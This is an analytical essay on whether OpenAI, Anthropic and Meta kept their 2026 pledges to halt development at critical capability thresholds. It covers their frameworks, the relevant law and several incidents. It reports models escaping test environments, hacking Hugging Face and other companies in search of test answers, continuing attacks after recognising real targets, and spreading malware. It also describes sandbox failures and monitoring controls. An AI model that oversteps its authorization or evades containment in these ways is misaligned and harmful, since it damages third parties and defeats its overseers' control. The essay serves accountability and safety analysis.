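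OpenAI's rewrite of its framework came after the letter. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also connected the decision to Astra. OpenAI did not say whether the revised framework would still include the promise to halt development.

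By September 28 OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In early guidelines, it proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. If OpenAI adopts this as a binding rule, the rule could be stricter than the pledge Sanders quoted, because the company would have to justify continuing even when no model had reached Critical. In November OpenAI described its safeguards from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by then.

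A dispute over staffing makes it harder to tell how well OpenAI was applying the framework in August. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Disbanding the team would not have cancelled the pledge, but it would have left unclear who would notice if a model reached a threshold.

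### Whether a company may release itself from a promise

The companies can argue in their defense that they published the rules for changing these policies along with the policies themselves, so nobody relying on the pledges had grounds to think they were permanent. METR lists a process for updates among the common elements of such policies, alongside the conditions for halting development. In early 2025 OpenAI (2025) told governments that its framework was "a living document".

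Some of the changes were improvements. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its flawed method of measuring the risk that remained after safeguards. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A company that could never amend its policy would have to keep following rules it knew did not work.

This defense works much better for changes in how a company keeps a promise than for removing the promise. An if-then commitment is meant to settle in advance what a company will do when stopping has become difficult. If the company can cancel the commitment at that point, it is only a forecast of what the company will probably want to do. Also, the person who receives a promise is normally the one who can release the other party from it. For example, someone who borrows money from a friend still owes it after announcing a new repayment policy.

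The comparison with a debt is imperfect, because the public gave the companies nothing directly in exchange. But governments did rely on the pledges to some extent. When Anthropic described its policy to the British government, it called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments while governments were deciding how much to regulate. A government that held back from regulating because of these promises cannot recover the lost time when a company changes its mind.

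The Seoul commitments complicate Anthropic's position in particular. At Seoul, it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. That promise does not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic can answer that the Seoul text lets a company's approach evolve if the company explains the change publicly, as Anthropic did. But that clause covers a company's approach, and if it also let a company drop the central promise, very little of the commitment would remain. Sanders could have made a stronger argument about Anthropic from the Seoul promise than from a 2023 policy that the company had openly replaced.

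In April 2025, OpenAI left its promise to halt in place but dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its framework, so a model's persuasive ability could no longer trigger a halt. Mowshowitz pointed out that the framework's first version had set a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

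The timing of a change to a pledge matters as much as its content. If a company amends a promise publicly, long before the trigger occurs and for reasons that would convince an outsider, it can fairly claim to have acted in good faith. If it amends the promise after the trigger has occurred, the change looks much more like a breach. By this standard OpenAI's rewrite deserves more suspicion than Meta's, because OpenAI announced it after finding that Astra might be Critical. However, OpenAI kept applying the old framework in the meantime, and a stricter replacement would remove most of the objection.

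The omission weakens Sanders' charge most in Anthropic's case. Anthropic withdrew its rule in February, so his August charge of betrayal holds only if the company broke the rule before then. The withdrawal would have supported a different accusation, that Anthropic had dropped its best-known safety promise as its models became more dangerous. Sanders would have had to argue that the withdrawal was wrong, which is harder than quoting a sentence, but his readers would have learned something true and damaging. With Meta, he missed a better quotation. OpenAI's pledge was still in force, so the omission doesn't affect that charge.

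### Who could enforce a pledge

Courts are unlikely to order any of these companies to pause because of its published pledge. Anthropic's policy is hard to treat as a contract because the company calls it a "voluntary framework" and members of the public gave nothing in return for it.

The most relevant American law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). They must also comply with the framework they publish. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it relies on transparency.

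The state attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but no other private party can sue under the law, according to the law firm Steptoe. A million dollars is little to companies that spend tens of billions on AI, so bad publicity may worry them more than the fine.

The larger obstacle is that Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework and distinguished it from the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did much the same with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If either company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it has not necessarily violated the framework that California can enforce.

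The highest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is almost word for word the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but the governance document does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches it. Under that document, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and may approve it for continued development if the risk is acceptable. The document also applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to models OpenAI uses internally, and Astra was still unreleased when Sanders wrote his letter.

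The legal document covers some things that the voluntary Preparedness Framework does not. Its threshold for a catastrophic incident is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level of harm that the framework addresses. It also has risk tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory.

Meta's position is less clear. If its Advanced AI Scaling Framework is also its framework under California law, the state's attorney general could act against Meta for continuing to develop a Critical model without validated safeguards. The state would still have to show that the model was Critical under a test that lets Meta decide the rating.

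SB 53 does not stop a company from changing its framework. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to its legal framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Anthropic supported the law partly because, in its words, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). A company can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly, which is how Anthropic replaced its voluntary pledge in February.

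New York's RAISE Act could not have helped Sanders in August 2026 because, although Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it in December 2025, it was not due to take effect until January 2027. The act resembles California's law. It relies on the state attorney general for enforcement and sets higher penalties for repeat violations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the pledges. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds all three in the European market. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models on August 2, 2026, eight days before the letter.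 A European regulator therefore had a better legal basis than a US senator for asking whether OpenAI or Anthropic should have stopped, though it would be enforcing the act rather than the pledges Sanders quoted.

Federal consumer protection law is another possible route, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data that customers had provided under the old ones. The case suggests that a company's right to amend a promise is limited once people have relied on it. To apply the same reasoning here, the FTC would have to show that the safety pledge misled consumers about something that affected their choices, such as whether to subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT. That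 is much harder to show than the misuse of customers' data. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's requirements would remain in force unless Congress or a court overrode them.

Most of the remaining checks exist because the companies agreed to them. Anthropic lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Such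 assessors could tell the public much more about whether a company is keeping a pledge, but they cannot order a halt. OpenAI had asked for binding rules in October, writing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments "should enact safety and security requirements".

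## Whether the thresholds had been reached

When Sanders wrote that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", one model, OpenAI's Astra, had probably reached its developer's Critical level, but he did not mention it. On August 7, three days before the letter, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on September 1. Sanders relied instead on hacking incidents at the three companies, a study of new viruses, and warnings from prominent people.

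Sanders' argument does not distinguish between an incident, a capability level and a failure of safeguards. An incident is something a model did. A capability level is what a model can do, even if it never does it. Safeguards fail when the measures meant to prevent harm are missing or do not work. The three pledges depend on different combinations of capability levels and safeguards. No incident triggers any of them, so a break-in matters only as evidence about a model's abilities or a company's safeguards.

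A more capable model can be less likely to attack targets outside its assignment. In one experiment from the system card for Astra, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target that was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort. Astra, which OpenAI rated as more dangerous, never did. But Astra did attack outside targets in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

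### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, and the models went looking for the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

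Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Sanders' statement that "OpenAI lost control of an AI model" is fair, because the models got around controls OpenAI had built to contain them and no person directed the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its safeguards also failed. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its extent. OpenAI connected its models to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

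Sanders could also have cited another OpenAI incident. The day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described how a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether the break-in also showed a Critical capability. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that several outside safety experts thought it might have, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. It never publicly rated the prototype Critical, and in September it called Astra the first model to receive that rating.

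The experts had a reasonable case. A model can be Critical under OpenAI's framework if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Nobody had given the prototype the goal of attacking Hugging Face, but it found previously unknown flaws in live systems, combined them and reached valuable data without human help.

However, some of the access came from login credentials left exposed on the internet, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face counted as a "hardened" target. The attack also required many copies of the prototype working together over several days, but this is a weak objection because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in the tests that supported its Critical rating.

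OpenAI said on July 28 that it would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework once it had completed its investigation. In September Representative Casar was still asking which level OpenAI had assigned to the models. If the outside experts were right, OpenAI had a Critical model in July without having identified it as one. Sanders could have argued this, but only by comparing the break-in with OpenAI's definition of Critical, which he did not mention.

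### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI said in both its August and September announcements that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence for Astra's Critical rating comes from automated tests and tests run by human experts.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
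| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long, multi-step attacks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because Astra's training data had probably included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

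The expert tests are closer to what the Critical definition describes. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Staff supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

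This is strong evidence that Astra could attack some well-protected systems on its own. It is less clear that Astra could attack "many" of them, as one of the two definitions of Critical requires. OpenAI described only two targets in its expert tests. Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, used Astra to find flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

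OpenAI evidently based its judgment on all the results, as its framework allows. If it was wrong, it was probably too cautious. A Critical rating required stronger safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's release, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid one. Tests like these also show only the minimum a model can do, because more time or better tools might reveal more.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement. On 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, Astra scored 78.05%, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High. OpenAI put one model over one of its three Critical thresholds, though a reader of Sanders' letter might think that AI in general had crossed a line.

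### What OpenAI knew on August 10

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the evening of August 6 and published the next day, was that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. When Sanders wrote his letter, no company had said that any model had reached the threshold, though he wrote as if this were established.

Twenty-two days after the letter, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations, not to new abilities Astra had gained in the meantime. So Astra was probably already Critical on August 10, although OpenAI had continued some work on it.

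On the wider reading of the trigger, OpenAI's pledge had probably taken effect by the day of the letter, but on the narrow reading, which waits for OpenAI's own finding, it took effect on September 1. The wider reading is closer to the purpose of an if-then commitment, because a company that had to act only when it was certain could delay acting by testing slowly.

Sanders was right about OpenAI's threshold, but his claim went slightly beyond the evidence available at the time, and he relied on the wrong evidence. He could have written that OpenAI itself suspected it had a Critical model, which would have been accurate on August 10 and much harder for OpenAI to dismiss.

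### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Sanders wrote that after internal reviews Anthropic and Meta "reported their models similarly escaped their control". The main problem is the word "similarly". OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to be sealed, whereas those at Anthropic and Meta used internet connections that people had left open by mistake.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
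|---|---|---|---|
| Date of disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 5 |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model | Muse Spark |
| How the models reached the internet | They exploited an unknown software flaw | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through a connection left open by mistake |
| Organizations whose systems the company said the models entered | Hugging Face, plus a few accounts on other services | Three, which Anthropic did not name | One, which Meta did not name |

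After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each run was an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had deliberately tried to escape.

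The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was inside a real company's systems and continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was not, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. The internal test model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

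So "escaped" is misleading for Anthropic, but "their control" is fair, because Claude did things that Anthropic did not want and did not discover until late July. The earliest incidents dated from April. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) were more careful on this point in a second letter from Congress on August 10, which requested hearings with the heads of AI companies. They described OpenAI's model as exploiting an unknown flaw to escape, treated Anthropic's incidents separately, and criticized Anthropic for failing to detect them for months.

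In partial defense of Sanders, some news coverage also blurred the difference. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Claude models had exploited weaknesses in their test environments, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors.

Anthropic later became more critical of its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described them as an operational failure and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

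That post also covers an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported publicly on August 4, six days before Sanders' letter. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. Testers had deliberately given it internet access this time, so a configuration error cannot explain the incident. It would have been a better example for Sanders than the three July cases.

Meta disclosed much less. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Muse Spark had exploited a security flaw at another company. The spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, which had also run the tests in Anthropic's three cases. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune that it was still investigating and would publish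 a full retrospective. On August 10, the public knew that Meta's model had attacked the wrong target, but not whether the model had realized it.

The safeguards failed, regardless of any intent on the models' part. Senator Blunt Rochester told Zuckerberg that such misconfigurations "are unacceptable when the stakes are this high". All three companies had deliberately weakened or removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, which left the test environment as the main protection. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on this one layer. But a model's use of a misconfiguration is weak evidence of its capability level, and Anthropic reported that Claude had used only basic techniques.

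### Anthropic's ratings and its two sets of rules

Anthropic had no Critical threshold, so Sanders' claim does not translate directly into its terms. By the day of the letter, Anthropic had moved to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8. The company's own assessments that year show a gradual increase in risk:

- **April:** Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.
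- **Mythos 5:** Anthropic called this the most capable model it had ever trained. It still rated the alignment risk very low and judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research.
- **August 14:** In a new Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

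The August report also revealed an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic did not find that any model met the "highly capable" standard that the delays in its current policy depend on.

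Anthropic's published ratings do not show that the company had to delay anything under the rules in force on August 10. Hacking ability would not have changed this, because Anthropic's policy did not treat cyberattacks as one of the main dangers. Mowshowitz found this exclusion odd. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior, since it had overlooked its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Both criticisms are reasonable. A model as good at hacking as Astra could cross OpenAI's highest threshold without crossing any of Anthropic's.

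The 2023 pledge that Sanders quoted is harder to judge, because Anthropic came close to saying that its safety work had fallen behind. In its August 31 post, Anthropic wrote that by early April "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", referring to attackers who might steal its models and to its growing internal use of AI agents. It also wrote that flaws in its training tasks had started "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

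These sentences are more useful to Sanders than anything else Anthropic published that summer, but they appeared three weeks after his letter. They do not prove that the 2023 condition had been met, because a company can fall behind new dangers and still have in place every measure on the list the pledge refers to.

Anthropic had arguably fallen short by the list's own standard, because the missing ASL-4 tests that counted against it with Opus 4 would also count against it with Mythos 5. But Anthropic had replaced the 2023 document by then, and the missing tests are weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 was too dangerous to develop.

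Anthropic's safeguards also plainly failed. In its August report, the company disclosed that it had run contractors' chats with Claude for eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025, and the report covers events up to mid-July 2026, so at least about half of the eleven months must have come before Anthropic withdrew its pause rule in February.

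This is closer to the quoted pledge than any of the hacking incidents, because ASL-3 required the filters. But Anthropic was using working filters elsewhere, so its ability to comply had not been outstripped, and the natural remedy was to turn the filters on. A missing filter is also a deployment problem, so it would not normally have stopped training.

### Whether Muse Spark was Critical

The hack was the only evidence Sanders offered that any Meta model was Critical, and it is not enough under either version of Meta's framework.

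For a Critical rating, the 2025 version required that a model "uniquely enable" an attack. By August 5, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into real companies, so Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not meet this requirement. Sanders cited those earlier incidents to show how dangerous AI had become, but they would have made it easier for Meta to avoid the Critical rating.

The 2026 version, which was in force at the time, had a looser test that removed much of that defense. Muse Spark had exploited a flaw at a real company, which is at least a reason to investigate. But the cyberattacks on Meta's list are difficult, and Meta did not say in its statement how hard the break-in was. If the target was as poorly protected as those in Anthropic's cases, the hack would be very weak evidence that Muse Spark could carry out the attacks on the list.

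Under the 2026 version, a model could also reach Critical through loss of control alone, but a model that uses an open connection to attack the wrong company has not necessarily evaded its monitors or misled its testers. Meta's promised retrospective could change this assessment, for example by showing that Muse Spark recognized its mistake and hid it.

Even a Critical rating would not have been enough to prove Sanders' case against Meta, because the sentence he quoted applies only if Meta also cannot mitigate the risk. Companies can usually fix a configuration error.

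### The new viruses

Sanders opened his letter with the news that AI had created new viruses. He was referring to a study that *Science* published on August 6, according to Common Dreams. He did not mention that the viruses infect bacteria, but he was warning about what such work could lead to, not about these viruses.

He also did not connect the study to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Each company's pledge covers its own models, so without that connection the study shows what some AI can do, but not that any of the three companies had reached a threshold.

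Designing the viruses would not have made an OpenAI or Meta model Critical. A virus that attacks only bacteria is not the kind of biological threat described in OpenAI's Critical threshold or the kind of weapon on Meta's list.

The study is relevant in a weaker sense, because designing one kind of virus may require some of the same knowledge as designing another. OpenAI uses this reasoning in its own tests, one of which has a model predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve over 30 days. OpenAI described the test as not directly relevant to threats, but thought that more advanced versions of the ability could help someone design dangerous viruses. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI set its provisional warning score at 9.40. The best version of Astra scored 12.58, so it did not reach the warning level.

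Astra also stayed below the warning scores on the three other tests that OpenAI used for Critical biological ability. It came fairly close on one, which tested how well it could predict the assembly of altered virus shells, scoring 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600. OpenAI chose the warning scores partly by surveying outside experts and said they were difficult to set. The results support a rating below Critical, but the margin is not precisely known.

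Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its models. Mythos 5 met the company's threshold for helping with known biological and chemical weapons but not its higher threshold for new ones, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was also below the higher threshold. MCNAIR describes that threshold as the point where a model could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team needs to design and use a new weapon.

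Gentic.news raised a good objection to relying on such findings, arguing that gaps in measurement bias companies toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. It proposed intermediate warning levels to correct this. The objection is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could watch Astra break into a browser, but no responsible company would let a model make a new weapon to see whether it could. The virus study is a reason to test more carefully, though it doesn't show that anyone had failed a test.

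### The quotations in the letter

Sanders used four quotations to suggest that experts agreed with him about the danger. None of the passages he quoted states that a model had reached a company's threshold.

Sanders wrote that one of the targeted companies had called the hack "an unprecedented event" that deserved an "unprecedented response". The quotation, from Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, is accurate. Sanders used it in an argument for stopping development, but Delangue wanted more openness and more defensive AI, not a pause. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", for details of the hack that others could study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. In OpenAI's July announcement, he had also called for broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere".

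The AI companies' employees had warned of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Because they were warning about what might happen, their statement supports preparing a way to slow down, which they asked for, but not the claim that it was already time to stop.

Yoshua Bengio's remark that the incidents "should serve as a wake-up call" also leaves open whether a threshold had been reached. Sanders reasonably applied it to the hacking incidents, and Bengio's standing as a researcher gives it weight, but people use the phrase as often for a danger still ahead as for one that has arrived.

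Sanders relied most on the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, whom he quoted immediately after claiming that the threshold had been reached. He gave no date or occasion for Ratcliffe's two comparisons, which Ratcliffe had softened with "akin to" and "almost like". An intelligence chief may well know things about AI-assisted attacks that the public does not, so his alarm deserves attention, even though he named no model or test in the quoted remarks.

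## What a pause would mean, and what the companies did

Sanders told the three companies to "Pause AI development". He did not say which models they should pause, how long they should wait or what would let them start again. He also told them to stand by their words, so a sympathetic reader could take the missing terms from their pledges, though each pledge has its own terms and all are narrower than his demand.

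| | What stops | Who decides | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders' letter | AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | The three chief executives, with the Senate to act if they refuse | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training of the model in question and of more powerful ones if containment measures are missing; only the release if deployment measures are missing | Anthropic | The missing measures are in place, or a study shows that the test was too cautious |
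| Meta, 2025 | The model that Meta rates Critical | A leadership team at Meta | Meta identifies adequate mitigations, or finds another barrier and lowers the rating |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The model that reaches Critical, on the most natural reading | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, though work without adequate safeguards must still wait |

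"Pause" is the mildest of the verbs because it implies a restart, while Meta's "stop" sounds final until one reads the steps behind it. But Sanders' request is broader than the pledges. Taken literally, a pause on "AI development" covers a small translation model at Meta as well as the next version of Astra. He probably meant something narrower, since he later refers to machines "that humans cannot control", and Axios described his renewed demand on September 3 as one for a pause on advanced AI. Even a pause on advanced AI would stop OpenAI's models at the High threshold, which the company's framework lets it keep training.

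There is a reasonable case for stopping more than one model, because if Astra can break into a well-protected browser, a later version probably can too. OpenAI acted on this in August, when it applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra or other cyber models and held back training runs for future versions of Astra. A halt on a family of related models therefore fits the purpose of the pledge, but a halt on everything that three companies are building would be much broader.

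None of the pledges specifies how long a halt would last. A halt under OpenAI's rule could last a few hours if the company had nearly finished writing its standard, while one under Meta's could last indefinitely if nobody found a mitigation.

The pledges also leave the decision with the companies, although by August the US government had shown that it could interrupt access to a model. Nolan (2026) described two cases in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. These measures kept customers from using finished models but did not require either company to stop developing new ones.

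### What OpenAI paused, and why

OpenAI's conduct is the main test of Sanders' charge, because its pledge was still in force in the wording he quoted and the company suspected that one of its models had met the pledge's condition. OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, for two different reasons.

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The break-in |
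| For two weeks after the break-in | Paused some reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, including some training for Astra | The break-in |
| August 7 | Paused all Astra work that did not meet new security controls | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No single event; OpenAI was setting higher safety and security requirements |
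| September 1 | Was still holding back some smaller experimental runs | Not stated |
| September 3 | Released Astra | Its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient |

The two-week pause is the best known of these steps, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI followed its halt rule. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in a post that discussed the break-in and the Astra finding together, so readers could easily assume that the Critical threshold had caused it. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and that it had used the time to harden its training systems. The company gave no exact dates, but if the pause began soon after July 20, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack, it was over or nearly over by August 6, when the company reached its finding about Astra.

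OpenAI made the matter even less clear when it briefed reporters. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, since some of them came from the Astra finding. According to Astra's system card, which gives the clearest sequence, OpenAI put strict controls on training and testing after the break-in, then added more once it determined that Astra might be Critical.

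On August 7, OpenAI took the step that corresponds to the pledge. It listed new controls, including isolated test environments, limits on which networks and tools a model could use, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Astra work that met the controls could continue, but the rest had to wait.

On August 18, some Astra training and testing met the requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. A pause on all development might have stopped that work too, if Sanders counted it as development.

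OpenAI had also created a much smaller kind of pause. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

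Sanders' claim on August 10 that the companies were "still racing ahead" oversimplified what OpenAI was doing. The company had announced the Astra pause three days earlier. It was also holding back its largest training run, but Sanders could not have known that because OpenAI disclosed it only on August 18.

### Whether OpenAI kept its word

OpenAI's defenders can say that it set stricter safeguards and let Astra's development continue only where it met them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. His description is broader than OpenAI's rule and closer to Anthropic's 2023 pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* quoted Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was proud "that we are erring on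 the side of caution." The article also noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks.

Some outsiders also approved of the pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, saw it as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He added that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Both were judging the pause as a safety measure, which can be sensible and still fall short of what a company promised.

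The argument that OpenAI broke its pledge depends on the word "halt". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the framework "prescribes safeguards that need to be implemented before development can continue", and he asked whether OpenAI would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before continuing. Nolan (2026) reported his comments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, along with similar views from Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network.

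All three spoke in July, two weeks before the Astra finding, about the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI arguably did what they wanted with the model that drove most of the attack. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it, but never rated it Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, stayed on sale with a High rating.

Under Calvin's argument, OpenAI would have had to stop all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. But some Astra training continued in August, when the company had published no such standard and was still rewriting its framework.

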